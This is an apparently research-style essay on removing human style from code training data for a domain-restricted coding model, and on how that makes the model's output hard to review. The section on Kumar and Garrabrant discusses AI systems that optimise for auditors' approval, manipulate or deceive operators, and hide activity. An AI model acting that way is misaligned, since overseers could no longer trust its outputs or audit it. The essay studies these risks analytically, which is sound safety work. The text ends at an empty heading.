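# Removing human style from code training data while keeping the model's code reviewable

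## Why a coding model might be kept from human style, and why review then becomes hard

A coding model is a language model that writes computer programs. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of source code, most of it from public repositories such as GitHub, and it learns to continue a program much as a human programmer would. It also learns a good deal about the people who write software, such as the words they use, what they find clear, and which mistakes they tend to miss. Some AI safety researchers think knowledge about people is a hazard in a powerful system, and have proposed training certain models on technical material alone. Such a model is called domain-restricted. Its developers hope to achieve isolation, meaning that the model has learned little or nothing about humans.

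Training a model only on a technical subject like code does not keep out human style, because programmers leave traces of themselves throughout their programs. One remedy is to convert the programs before training into a form without names, comments or layout. But human reviewers rely on these to follow a program, and a model that has never seen them will presumably not write them. It may then produce code that nobody can check by reading, which is awkward for a system built for safety.

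### Kumar and Garrabrant's case against human models

The general case for isolation comes mainly from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI safety. By a human model they mean anything in an AI system that represents what people want, approve of or think. Much safety research relied on such models because human values are hard to write down, and a system might instead learn them from behaviour and ratings. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more practical work on systems without human models.

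Kumar and Garrabrant's first reason is that an audit is less independent when the system being audited models humans. Suppose engineers want a very capable AI system to design the transit network of a new city. They try it on invented city data, and it produces sensible-looking designs with metrics and arguments in their favour. If the system models transport but not people, a design that looks good is probably good. If it also models what people approve of, it can optimise for approval directly, and the engineers have to worry that it did so wherever approval and quality differ. Similarly, a high exam score is weaker evidence that a student understands the subject if the student learned from past papers instead. Kumar and Garrabrant express this as mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's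 outputs and the human judgement used to audit them.

Bayes' rule gives a feel for the size of the effect. Let G mean that an output is good and L that it looks good to the auditor. Then

P(G | L) = P(L | G) P(G) / [P(L | G) P(G) + P(L | not G) P(not G)].

In an invented example, half of all outputs are good, and 90% of the good ones pass the audit. If 10% of the bad ones also pass, an output that passes has a 0.9 probability of being good. If the system has learned what auditors like and 60% of its bad outputs pass, that probability drops to 0.6.

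This argument assumes that good outputs pass the audit more often than bad ones, and that assumption matters for code. If the auditor can't understand the output, both pass at the same rate, and P(G | L) is one half, as it was before the audit. The audit then provides no evidence about whether the output is good, even if it is fully independent. Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind designs that a person could read and judge. Their argument is a reason to trust verdicts on those designs more, but it doesn't provide a way to make unreadable output readable.

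Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that audits are fully independent. If engineers reject a flawed design, debug the system and run it again, the cycle favours versions whose flaws the auditors miss. They call this outer-loop optimisation and expect it to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its auditors, where the optimisation happens far more often.

The next reason is ordinary bugs. Developers may have a sound theory of safe AI and implement it wrongly, and a faulty system can do more harm if it contains a model of people. A system that mistakenly pursues an objective without limit is less frightening if the objective is solving puzzles than if it is human preferences with the sign reversed. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while fine-tuning GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write fluent text of the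 kind raters had been told to rate lowest. Kumar and Garrabrant put manipulation in the same category, since a good psychological model of people makes it easier to hide activity from operators, break into secure systems and persuade people. Threats also belong in this category, because outsiders could put pressure on a system that pursues accurately encoded human values by threatening to harm what people value.

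Two further reasons are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such a model "mind crime". A system that predicts goal-directed creatures may also develop parts with goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling adds only a little to this risk.

They did not consider the case decisive, and they acknowledged its drawbacks. It is unclear how to make good use of a system that knows nothing of what people want, because somebody then has to specify every task completely, and attempts to do so tend to leave out things people care about. Imitating human thinking may also be the best way to achieve high performance. Even abstract tasks reveal some information about whoever set them. One reader of the essay argued that each bit of information about what humans want narrows the range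 of things a system might do, so a system with few such bits will be limited in how useful it can be.

### STEM AI

In 2020 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a training proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect the inside of a neural network, to make sure that the model reasons only about such problems. Drawing on Kumar and Garrabrant, Hubinger argued that a system without complex models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people.

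He thought it likely that the best possible solver of STEM problems would still have aims at odds with human ones, so safety would depend on the sandbox keeping the model from reaching that level of ability. The sandbox alone does not guarantee safety, because a model that considers only what is inside it could build other models that consider what is outside. He thought STEM AI could be useful in areas such as protein folding and nanotechnology, where technical answers alone could be worth a great deal. But he saw a large gap in its usefulness, because it cannot help with research on aligning other AI systems with people when its own safety depends on not thinking about people at all.

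### Code is technical and full of people

Protein folding is a natural problem, but people write programs, largely for other people to read, so it is doubtful that ordinary programming belongs on Hubinger's list. Software researchers describe source code as having two channels, which *NatGen* (2022) calls formal and natural. Compilers and interpreters use the formal channel, which fixes exactly what a program does, while people commonly rely on the natural channel of variable names, comments and the like. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) offers an account of why the natural channel constrains programmers. Many different programs can produce the same behaviour, and if readers were infallible machines, a developer could choose any of them, however bizarre. Human readers have limits, so developers keep to forms that others will follow.

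The choice of one program among many equivalent ones therefore carries information about people. Human trace is all such information, whether it concerns an author's habits or human affairs in general. Authorship style is the part that helps identify who wrote a program, and some of it may survive compilation.

There is a lot of it. Identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables, functions and so on, make up about 70% of the characters in a body of code on average, according to an earlier study that *On the Generation, Structure, and Semantics of Grammar Patterns in Source Code* (2020) cites. For *StarCoder* (2023), an open coding model, 1,399 crowd-workers went through 12,000 files of roughly 50 lines each and marked 22,950 pieces of personal information, among them names, e-mail addresses and passwords. (The sample seems to have favoured files likely to contain such things, so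 this is no estimate of the rate in code at large.)

Code datasets also contain plain conversation. *EngGPT2* (2026) used StarCoderData as part of its training data. That collection holds 783 GB of code in 86 programming languages, along with 54 GB of GitHub issues (threads where users report and discuss faults), 32 GB of commits (recorded changes with a note from whoever made them), and 13 GB of notebooks that mix code with explanation. Issues and commits make up about a tenth of the total.

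Developers already clean code training data for reasons other than removing human style. IBM's *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes discarding files with too many hateful or profane words, including those in comments, and replacing names, e-mail addresses and passwords with placeholders. A file cleaned this way can still contain paragraphs of English and a function called `calculate_overtime_pay`.

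Choosing training data for safety is also a familiar idea. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it as an effective way to limit a model's knowledge of how to mount cyber or biological attacks. This usually means leaving documents out. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the nearest experiment to isolation so far, researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI systems. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by resampling from the rest. The resulting corpus had 550 billion tokens (word fragments) and very little text about AI. A blocklist for traces of people would presumably flag almost every file in a code repository and leave almost nothing to resample from, so isolation would require altering files instead of removing them.

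### What conversion would do

Canonicalization rewrites programs into a standard form, so that different ways of writing the same thing look alike. One programmer writes `total = total + x` and another writes `sum += x`; after canonicalization, the training data would contain a single version of both. If C₁ to Cₙ are all the programs that carry out some behaviour M, an ideal canonicalizer turns them all into the same text, and a model trained on that text cannot learn which Cᵢ a person preferred. A practical canonicalizer merges only the variants its rules cover, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. Even an ideal canonicalizer would preserve M, so a payroll program would still calculate pay.

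An abstract syntax tree (AST) represents a program's grammatical structure as a tree. The expression `price * quantity + tax` becomes an addition with two branches, one of which is a multiplication. The tree omits spacing and layout, and normally comments too. It keeps names unless somebody replaces them.

Compilers use an intermediate representation (IR) between source code and machine code. A common example is LLVM IR, from the LLVM compiler project. In IR, loops and nested conditions become short blocks of simple operations with jumps between them. IR also uses a small set of data types. *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation* (2026) lists primitive types that do not depend on the source language and four derived types: pointers, arrays, structures and functions.

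Assembly is a textual form of the processor's instructions, such as adding the contents of two registers (small storage slots inside the processor) or jumping to another part of the program if a result was zero. It varies between processor families. A variable the programmer named `price` typically becomes a register or a position in memory.

Compiler engineers designed IR and assembly to make programs run, and run fast, so any loss of human traces during compilation is a side effect.

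### The objection from oversight

Garrabrant returned to the subject in a recorded 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. By then he had a different main reason for avoiding human models. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people. He had no hope of telling whether a system models people to help them or to manipulate them. If the system were kept from modeling people at all, an overseer might at least be able to check that it complied.

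The main counterargument, as Shah summed it up, is that isolating a system from human information gives up human oversight of its thinking. Feedback on results can contain almost no human information, as when a proof is checked for correctness. But when people look at how a system reached an answer and reward the reasoning they like, their judgements contain a lot of information about them, and the system is likely to learn it in order to satisfy them. Shah guessed, with a number he said he had made up, that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but add only about 1% in a marketing system. Developers who keep a system isolated would have to do without this feedback, and the system might then reach its answers by methods that nobody has examined.

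Neither Garrabrant nor Shah thought isolation was likely to work. Garrabrant wanted people to explore it because he had little faith in the alternatives, while Shah put his hopes in better oversight. Shah also thought a STEM system might be the less risky option while it was only somewhat smarter than humans, but the much more frightening one once it was far smarter and could learn about people quickly if it had reason to.

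The difficulty with code is similar, because the measure meant to make the system safe also makes it harder to supervise. But the conversation was about the system's internal reasoning, while code review is about its output. The model learns about the people who read its finished programs only if their verdicts go back into training, which is the outer loop that Kumar and Garrabrant described, or if someone retrains it to write in a way they like. Good transparency tools would not remove the problem with code, because an engineer who could follow the model's reasoning perfectly would still have to decide whether a particular file of assembly is safe to run.

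### The argument in six premises

For code, the worry can be stated as a chain, in which "the generator" means the domain-restricted model that writes the code under review. Code is reviewable if a competent person can judge, in the time available, whether it does what it should and nothing else.

1. Reviewers depend on human conventions: names, comments, layout and familiar ways of doing things.
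2. Canonicalization removes these conventions from the training data, and so from the generator's output.
3. The output is therefore not reviewable directly.
4. Oversight therefore needs lifting, the translation of low-level code into a higher-level form. A program, a model or a person may act as the lifter.
5. Lifting restores human conventions, since the point of it is to give reviewers something they can read.
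6. This undoes part of the isolation.

This argument could fail in several places. Reviewers may need some conventions much more than others, and canonicalization may remove less human style than the name implies. The case for lifting assumes that people must read code to oversee it, but a mathematical proof about the program might serve instead. The last premise depends on where the restored conventions end up. A lifter kept separate from the generator would resemble the weaker translator in *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*, which translates between human operators and a scientist model that works only in Sumerian.

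### Whether anyone has built one

Nobody appears to have built such a system. A short search of papers and the web in October 2026 found no model trained on canonicalized code to keep it ignorant of people, but the search could have missed one, and a company might not publish such work. For now, evidence on the six premises has to come from projects with other aims.

The closest of these is IRIS-14B, the model described in *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation*. Its developers compiled the same C programs with GCC and Clang, then trained the model on the paired outputs, which were in GIMPLE (GCC's representation) and LLVM IR. This shows that a model can learn from compiler IR, but the purpose was to translate between the two compilers, not to keep human style out of the training data. *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025) works one level lower, with a benchmark for language models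 that turn LLVM IR into assembly. *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025) tested general-purpose models on writing assembly from source code. The models often made mistakes with instructions, registers and symbols, and the paper concluded that relying on them alone had no practical value at that stage. Coding models have improved a good deal since that assessment in November 2025.

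Most safety research on restricted models has taken a different approach from removing human style. Yoshua Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes a programme that would transform its training data before use, as canonicalization does, but would train on everything that current frontier models do, "including text that people write".

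## What one function loses at each level of canonicalization

A short C function for an imaginary bank shows what each kind of conversion removes. `may_withdraw` decides whether a customer may take out some money. It receives the balance, the amount requested, the total already taken that day and the customer's daily limit, all in whole pounds and never negative. It should return 1, for yes, if the amount does not exceed the balance and the day's total, including the new amount, does not exceed the limit. The correct version does this in one line, where `&&` means "and":

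```c
return amount <= balance && taken_today + amount <= daily_limit;
```

Suppose the programmer forgets to add `amount` in the second test:

```c
return amount <= balance && taken_today <= daily_limit;
```

If a customer with a balance of 1000 and a daily limit of 500 has already withdrawn 450 and requests another 300, the correct version adds 450 and 300 to get 750 and refuses the request. The faulty version compares only the 450 with the limit and allows the withdrawal. It would even let a customer who had withdrawn nothing that day empty the account at once. The two versions give the same result for many ordinary requests, so a few quick tests could easily miss the difference.

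The listings of the faulty version at each level are schematic. They have the form that a formatter, parser or compiler would produce, but leave out the headers and attributes that real tools add.

### Layout and comments

The programmer's original might look like this:

```c
/* Yes only if the account covers it and today's total,
   this withdrawal included, stays within the limit. */
int may_withdraw(int balance, int amount,
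                 int taken_today, int daily_limit)
{
    return    amount      <= balance
           && taken_today <= daily_limit;
}
```

A careful reviewer can find the mistake by reading. According to the comment, the day's total includes this withdrawal, but the second test leaves it out.

A formatter replaces the programmer's spacing and line breaks with standard ones:

```c
/* Yes only if the account covers it and today's total,
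   this withdrawal included, stays within the limit. */
int may_withdraw(int balance, int amount, int taken_today, int daily_limit) {
    return amount <= balance && taken_today <= daily_limit;
}
```

The programmer had lined up the two tests in columns, a habit that might help to identify them, and that alignment has gone. The reviewer can still find the mistake in the same way. (Some languages leave a formatter less to remove. In Python, indentation is part of the grammar.)

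Removing the comment does more damage:

```c
int may_withdraw(int balance, int amount, int taken_today, int daily_limit) {
    return amount <= balance && taken_today <= daily_limit;
}
```

The names still give a reviewer good reason to suspect a bug, because a function that decides on a withdrawal ought to count that withdrawal towards a daily limit, and this one doesn't. But another bank might block withdrawals only after a customer has gone over the limit, which would make the line correct. Without the comment, the reviewer has to ask somebody what the rule is.

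### Names, and two kinds of defect

The next step replaces the names with single letters:

```c
int f(int a, int b, int c, int d) {
    return b <= a && c <= d;
}
```

Now nothing in the code shows that the second test is wrong. A parcel company could use the same function to check whether a parcel of width `b` and height `c` fits into a locker of width `a` and height `d`. The function would be correct there but is wrong at the bank, and a reviewer can't tell from the code alone which case applies.

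The missing addition is a defect against intent, which a reviewer can find only by comparing the code with what it was meant to do. An intrinsic defect is visible from the code and the rules of the language alone. Running the function isn't enough to reveal the missing addition, because `f(1000, 300, 450, 500)` returns 1 and a reviewer who doesn't know what the numbers stand for has no reason to expect 0. With a separate specification of the function, the reviewer could find the fault at this level or any lower one.

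The correct version also has an intrinsic defect. Without names, its test is `b <= a && c + b <= d`. On most current machines an `int` holds values up to 2,147,483,647, and C does not define what happens when a sum of two `int` values exceeds that. The check `b <= a` does not prevent this, because `a` can be as large as `b`. Suppose the balance and the amount are both 2,147,483,647, with 450 already taken and a limit of 500. If the sum wraps around, as it usually does in the processor, it becomes −2,147,483,199, which is below 500, so the function allows the withdrawal. Few customers have such a balance, but the function does not rule it out.

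A reviewer who knew nothing about banks could find this overflow and fix it by doing the addition in 64 bits. The faulty version contains no addition and can't overflow. So a reviewer working without names would report a problem in the correct version and approve the faulty one.

Names also show where the same variable is reused, and renaming can preserve that. *STRIDE* (Green, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that guesses variable names and types in decompiled programs. Before comparing pieces of code, the tool numbers the variables in order of appearance. `a1 * a2` and `z4 * z5` then look identical, while `r3 * r3` remains different because it multiplies a value by itself. Renaming the variables in `may_withdraw` this way would remove their descriptive names, but a reviewer could still see that the correct version uses the second parameter twice and the faulty version uses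 it once.

Sometimes an engineer can infer a function's purpose from its structure alone. Green and colleagues show the Hex-Rays decompiler's output for a compiled function that adds an entry to a dictionary. With the original names and types, its first test is `dict->size >= dict->max_size`. Without them, the test becomes `*a1 >= a1[1]`, but the control flow is the same. An experienced engineer would notice that the function compares two integers and stops early if the first has reached the second. Otherwise, it uses the first as a position in two arrays and increases it by one. The two integers are probably a current size and a maximum. This inference works because many programs contain tables that fill up. A bank's rule about daily limits is not such a common pattern, and without names, its two comparisons joined by "and" could mean almost anything.

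### A normalized syntax tree

In a normalized AST, the faulty function might look like this:

```text
function (int, int, int, int) -> int
  return
    and
      less-or-equal
        parameter 2
        parameter 1
      less-or-equal
        parameter 3
        parameter 4
```

This level removes some of the programmer's remaining choices, such as whether to write `a >= b` or `b <= a`, or whether to use an `if` that returns 1 and an `else` that returns 0. A normalizer with rules for these cases produces the same tree for all of them. The reviewer can still establish everything that was clear from the renamed C, though the tree takes up more lines.

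The rules have to account for the order of evaluation. C evaluates the right side of `&&` only if the left side is true. Swapping the two comparisons would be harmless in the faulty version but could create a new fault in the correct one. With a balance of 1000 and an amount of 2,147,483,647, the first test fails and the function never performs the addition. After a swap, it would add first and overflow. A normalizer therefore has to keep the programmer's order unless it can show that the order makes no difference, so a little of the programmer's choice may survive even at this level.

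### LLVM IR and the record of signed overflow

Compiled to optimised LLVM IR, without variable names, the faulty function looks roughly like this:

```llvm
define i32 @f(i32 %0, i32 %1, i32 %2, i32 %3) {
  %5 = icmp sle i32 %1, %0
  %6 = icmp sle i32 %2, %3
  %7 = select i1 %5, i1 %6, i1 false
  %8 = zext i1 %7 to i32
  ret i32 %8
}
```

The four parameters are `%0` to `%3`, and `i32` means a 32-bit integer. `icmp sle` tests whether one signed number is less than or equal to another. The `select` line does the work of `&&`: if the first test passed, it takes the result of the second, and otherwise it takes false. `zext` widens the one-bit answer to an ordinary integer. (The compiler reserves number 4 for the block of instructions itself, so the first result is `%5`.)

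The nested expression is now split into numbered steps, one per line, and the reviewer has to follow the numbers to reconstruct the condition. This is easy with five instructions but tedious with five hundred. The missing addition is just as hard to spot as it was in the renamed C.

In the correct version, the addition appears as:

```llvm
%6 = add nsw i32 %2, %1
```

`nsw` stands for "no signed wrap". Gohman (2011) explains in *The nsw story* why he added this flag to LLVM. LLVM attaches signedness to operations rather than types, so the type `i32` does not record whether a number is signed. A comparison can be signed (`sle`) or unsigned (`ule`), but addition is the same instruction for both, so for many years the IR did not record that a C program's signed addition must not overflow. Gohman wanted to speed up programs that repeatedly converted 32-bit loop counters to 64 bits on 64-bit machines.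 These conversions slowed a simple copying loop by about 12% on his computer, and the compiler could avoid them only when the counter was known not to overflow.

A reviewer can use the same flag to see which additions must stay within range, but the program does not check this assumption while running. If one of them overflows, the result is what LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour calls poison, a special value that makes most later results that depend on it poison too.

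This makes overflow harder to analyse in IR than in C. Gohman points out that a tool can detect signed overflow in C quite easily by inserting a check at every signed operation. In IR, an overflow may do no harm if the program never uses the result, so a tool would have to follow the poison through memory and branches, which could take exponential time.

This can happen in the correct version of `may_withdraw`. The optimised code may compute the sum whether or not the first test passes, because addition takes little time. If the amount exceeds the balance, `select` ignores the second test and any poison in it. Replacing `select` with an `and` instruction would let the poison through, even though the two look equivalent. LLVM's manual warns against this replacement, using a very similar pair of comparisons. A reviewer has to know such rules to check the IR, but can check the C version knowing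 only that `&&` skips the second test when the first fails.

### Stripped assembly

On an x86-64 processor running Linux, the faulty function could become:

```asm
cmp   esi, edi
setle al
cmp   edx, ecx
setle cl
and   al, cl
movzx eax, al
ret
```

By convention, the four parameters arrive in the registers `edi`, `esi`, `edx` and `ecx`, in that order. Each `cmp` compares two parameters, and the `setle` after it records whether the first was less than or equal to the second. The last three lines combine the comparison results and return the final value. The function has no name or parameter list at this level, so the reviewer infers the four parameters from the registers that the code reads before writing to them.

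The correct version has one more instruction, `add edx, esi`, just before the second comparison. The *Intel Pentium Instruction Set Reference* says that ADD "does not distinguish between signed or unsigned operands". The processor sets one flag if the result is out of range as a signed number and another if it is out of range as an unsigned number. In `may_withdraw`, the next comparison overwrites both flags before the program reads them.

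The reviewer can still work out what happens with very large numbers. `setle` is a signed test, so a sum that wraps around to a negative number will pass it. But the processor's rules define `add` to wrap around, and programmers rely on this in checksums and random number generators. C's rules made the overflow a fault, and the IR kept a mark of that. The assembly has no such mark, so the reviewer needs some idea of the function's purpose to tell whether the wrap is a mistake, and an intrinsic defect has partly become a defect against intent.

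For this kind of fault, assembly does have the advantage of showing what the compiler chose to do. In one of Gohman's examples, a C program adds 1 to the largest `int` and stores the result in a 64-bit variable. If the compiler widens both numbers before adding, the answer is 2,147,483,648. If it adds them as 32-bit numbers first, the answer must be something else. C leaves the overflow undefined, so the compiler may do either, and only the compiled code shows which it did.

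### Names that survive compilation

The IR and assembly versions of `may_withdraw` have no names because somebody removed them, but compilers often keep some, depending on their settings. *kbuild* (Desaulniers, 2022), a change to the Linux kernel's build scripts, compares two versions of the IR that Clang produces for one kernel function. The parameters are `%0` to `%4` in one version and `%n`, `%inp`, `%outp`, `%exp` and `%end_time` in the other. By default, Clang builds with internal checks switched on keep the names, while the releases that Linux distributions package usually discard them. A collection of IR files might therefore have or lack variable names for reasons unrelated to the programs.

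Even the version without variable names keeps the function's name, `core_sys_select`, and the name of a data structure, `poll_wqueues`. A reviewer who saw `may_withdraw` at the top of IR with no other names would know that the function concerned withdrawals, but would have to guess which parameter was the daily limit.

Debug information can bring back much more. Programmers ask the compiler for it so they can follow a running program through its source code. For `may_withdraw`, the compiler would attach a record to each parameter giving its name, its type and the line that declares it. LLVM's guide to source-level debugging explains how these records pass from the IR into the finished program, usually in a format called DWARF. The records survive heavy optimisation, although a debugger may report that a particular value was "optimized out". Debug information does not normally include comments,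 so a reviewer who had it would be in roughly the same position as with the uncommented C, suspicious of the second test but not certain.

Debug information can also add human traces that were never in the code. An example function in LLVM's guide has three variables called X, Y and Z and reveals almost nothing about its author. But its debug information records the folder where a developer compiled it, including the developer's user name.

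A function's name can also survive compilation as an exported symbol. If code in other files calls `may_withdraw`, the linker, which joins compiled files into a program, has to find the function by name, so the name stays in a symbol table. The `strip` tool can be run on compiled files afterwards, and GNU's *strip(1)* lists separate options for removing all symbols, removing only debug data and keeping selected symbols. Functions that a shared library offers to other programs must keep their names, because those programs look them up by name when they start.

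LLVM has a similar tool for IR, called `strip`. According to LLVM's list of compiler passes, it can delete register names, internal function names and debug information, and makes code "much less readable". Another pass removes symbols but keeps the debug information. Developers who wanted to train a model on nameless IR would have to choose these settings deliberately and check the result.

### Removing some things and keeping others

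Compiling source to assembly usually removes information in a fixed order, but developers preparing training data can choose what to keep. They could keep an AST with its original names, which drops the layout but leaves the reviewer with words like `taken_today`. They could also use C with meaningless names, which keeps the loops and nested expressions, or IR with debug information, which keeps the names but not the expressions.

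Loops show the benefit of stopping canonicalization before IR. Gohman's copying loop is a single `for` statement, and it would still obviously be a loop with all its variables renamed. In IR, the reader has to recognise it from a conditional jump back to its start. *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several models could reconstruct the control flow of 164 small programs from their IR. GPT-4, the best of them, recovered only 9 of 125 loop connections. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its failures are weak evidence about human readers, but they suggest that loops are harder to recognise in IR than in source code.

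Renaming the C already removes the words a reviewer would need to notice the missing addition in the code. For the bank's fault, the levels below the renamed C therefore make little difference. Developers who want to remove programmers' vocabulary from the training data could stop at that level and spare reviewers the extra work of reading IR or assembly, but reviewers would still lack the words they need to find the fault. Experiments are needed to measure how much real readers depend on names, as opposed to comments or layout.

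The table compares the levels for `may_withdraw`, assuming no separate specification and no debug information or symbols in the compiled forms.

| Level | What is removed at this step | Intrinsic defects, such as the overflow | Defects against intent, such as the missing addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original C | Nothing | Visible | Visible: the code contradicts the comment |
| Standard formatting | The programmer's spacing and line breaks | Visible | Visible |
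| Comments removed | The written rule | Visible | Suspected from the names |
| Names replaced | The vocabulary of banking | Visible | Not visible |
| Normalized AST | Choices between equivalent ways of writing the tests | Visible | Not visible |
| LLVM IR | Nested expressions; loops, where there are any | Visible, with `nsw` marking the addition, but harder to analyse | Not visible |
| Stripped x86-64 assembly | Declared parameters and types; the `nsw` mark | Partly visible: the wrap can be worked out, but it may be deliberate | Not visible |

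## What experiments show about readers' reliance on names, comments and layout

Programmers seldom work through a function one instruction at a time. They look for beacons, parts of the code from which an experienced reader can recognise what the whole is for. Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, regard names as the most important beacons in many programs, because documentation is often missing or out of date. But a beacon can also be a familiar pattern, such as these lines of Java:

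```java
f = a[e];
a[e] = a[d];
a[d] = f;
```

In one of the methods that Avidan and Feitelson used in their experiment, a loop swaps two entries of an array, moving `e` down and `d` up until they meet. A programmer can recognise that this reverses the array without a single descriptive name. Renaming variables destroys the words in a program but leaves patterns like this one intact, so how much it harms review depends on how much of a reader's understanding comes from the words.

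Layout is less of a concern because a formatter can restore standard spacing and indentation without knowing what the program is for. Reviewers can therefore have well-formatted code whatever the training data looked like. No tool can restore a programmer's names and comments as mechanically, and most of the useful experiments concern names.

### Finding a known defect

Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, asked 72 professional C# developers to find mistakes in six short functions. Each function had three versions, identical except that their names were full words, abbreviations such as `rqs` for `request`, or single letters. Every developer saw all three styles, on different functions. Three of the functions contained a semantic defect, meaning that the code ran but did the wrong thing. For example, one was supposed to join two lists end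 to end but wrote the second list's items to the wrong positions. The other three contained a syntax error, such as a missing bracket.

The developers found 19% more semantic defects per minute when names were full words than when they were abbreviations or letters. The effect was small to medium, with an average gain of about a third of the standard deviation of the gains across developers. Abbreviations were no better than letters. Naming made no significant difference for syntax errors. This fits the distinction between intrinsic defects and defects against intent, since a missing bracket is wrong under the rules of the language, whatever the program is for.

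Hofmeister and colleagues illustrate the advantage of using words as names with a login function that wrongly compares the password with the stored user name. The mistake is easier to see when the last line contains `password == user` than when it contains `p == u1`. A careful reader of the version with letters could still notice that the function fetches a value called `p1` and never uses it. When code doesn't do what was intended, its structure sometimes contains a clue like this, although the missing addition in `may_withdraw` leaves none.

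The 19% figure probably understates what a reviewer of name-free code would lose. Every function in the experiment began with a comment stating its purpose, and when the names were single letters, the comment also explained what each letter meant. The developers looked back at these comments for longer when the names were poor. So the experiment measured the effect of having to look names up, and a reviewer of canonicalized code would have no comments to look them up in.

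The result also concerns only speed. Hofmeister and colleagues excluded people who failed to find a defect after three attempts, so their data cannot show whether poor names cause reviewers to miss more defects. The developers also knew that each function contained exactly one mistake, whereas an ordinary reviewer doesn't know whether there is anything to find and may stop looking sooner.

A later experiment by Schankin, Berger and Holt, reported in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, had a similar result. The 88 Java developers found a semantic defect about 14% faster with descriptive names than with shorter, vaguer ones, and they jumped back and forth in the code less often. As before, the advantage disappeared when they looked for a syntax error.

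### Explaining code that has no comments

In *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues tested readers in a situation closer to that of a reviewer without documentation. They removed all comments from twelve functions, renamed each function `fXX`, and made versions whose other identifiers were words, abbreviations or single letters. The 128 participants ranged from students to people with over forty years of experience. Each participant studied a function for a minute or two, then described its purpose from memory and said how confident they were. Finally, they picked from a list the names they remembered. Two of the researchers rated the descriptions, in no fixed order, from 1 (incorrect) to 5 (correct), with 0 for a missing answer.

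| Measure | Full words | Abbreviations | Single letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmeister and colleagues: median time to find a semantic defect | 1 min 24 s | 1 min 39 s | 1 min 40 s |
| Hofmeister and colleagues: median time to find a syntax error | 39 s | 37 s | 36 s |
| Lawrie and colleagues: average rating of descriptions, out of 5 | 3.91 | 3.72 | 3.10 |
| Lawrie and colleagues: average confidence, out of 5 | 3.68 | 3.55 | 3.07 |
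| Lawrie and colleagues: share of names correctly recalled | 81% | 81% | 72% |

The description ratings matter most for code review because they show that people misunderstood the code, not just that they took longer to read it. With single-letter names, the average rating fell from close to "mostly correct" to about "half right". Confidence also fell, which is mildly reassuring because reviewers who know they haven't understood something can at least refuse to approve it.

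The effect varied a lot between functions, and only three of the twelve showed a significant difference between words and letters. Each version of a function had about 30 readers and the researchers applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons, so they could easily have missed moderate effects. But readers with letters did no worse at all on quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list that anyone who has taken an algorithms course can recognize by its structure.

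Two of the three functions with clear differences came from production code and the third from a textbook. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that names matter more outside standard algorithms. Two functions against one is thin evidence, but the conclusion is plausible, because code for a company's own refund or withdrawal rules has no textbook structure for readers to recognise. The textbook function was the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. Its full-word version contained the name `isPrimeNumber`, which largely reveals what the function does, and descriptions of that version averaged 4.98 out of 5.

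In this experiment, too, the worst condition was milder than true name-free code, because the single letters were initials. `isPrimeNumber` became `pn`, for example, and a reader might guess the meaning from that. Conventional letters also carry some meaning on their own. Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues examined 1,000 popular GitHub projects in five languages in *Meaningful Identifier Names* and found that programmers often use single letters, most obviously `i` for loop counters.

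*Comprehending Test Code* (2019) describes an experiment by Fakhoury and colleagues that combined eye tracking with near-infrared brain imaging. Poor vocabulary in the code made it harder for developers to understand the code and do their tasks.

### Decompiled programs with random names

All the functions discussed so far fit on one screen. Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013), in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, tested people on whole programs because they wanted to know how well software companies can protect their products from tampering. Their readers were 74 students, from undergraduates to PhD students, at four universities. The two programs, a car racing game and a chat client, each had a little over 1,000 lines of Java.

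The students worked on decompiled code, as a real attacker would. In the renamed code, an obfuscation tool had replaced the names of classes, fields and operations with random ones. Decompilation had discarded the comments and original layout from every version, so comparing ordinary and renamed code isolates the effect of the names. For the racing game, the students had to find the width of the entrance to the refuelling area and the lines that count laps, then change the program so that cars could cut across the middle of the track and never run out of fuel. They could run the program while they worked. The researchers tested the changes and timed each task.

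They also tried a more elaborate defence called opaque predicates, which are conditions whose results the obfuscator knows in advance but a reader can't easily work out. One branch contains the real code and the other a faulty imitation that never runs. Opaque predicates more than tripled the length of both programs, while renaming left the length unchanged. Yet renaming was better at preventing the students from completing their changes.

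That is the best evidence here for premise 1. Readers coped better with a program three times as long and full of false trails than with one of the original length whose names meant nothing. This is probably partly because the tasks concerned fuel, laps and chat rooms. A student can search for `fuel` if the names are meaningful, but otherwise has to find the relevant code by following the program's behaviour. Code reviewers often start the same way, by looking for the part of a program that handles a particular real-world matter.

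But the participants were students, and Ceccato and colleagues limit their conclusion to the tasks they chose. None of the participants had to decide whether a program was safe. Finding the code that controls the fuel is easier in one respect than reviewing it, because participants could stop searching as soon as they found it.

### When a wrong name is worse than none

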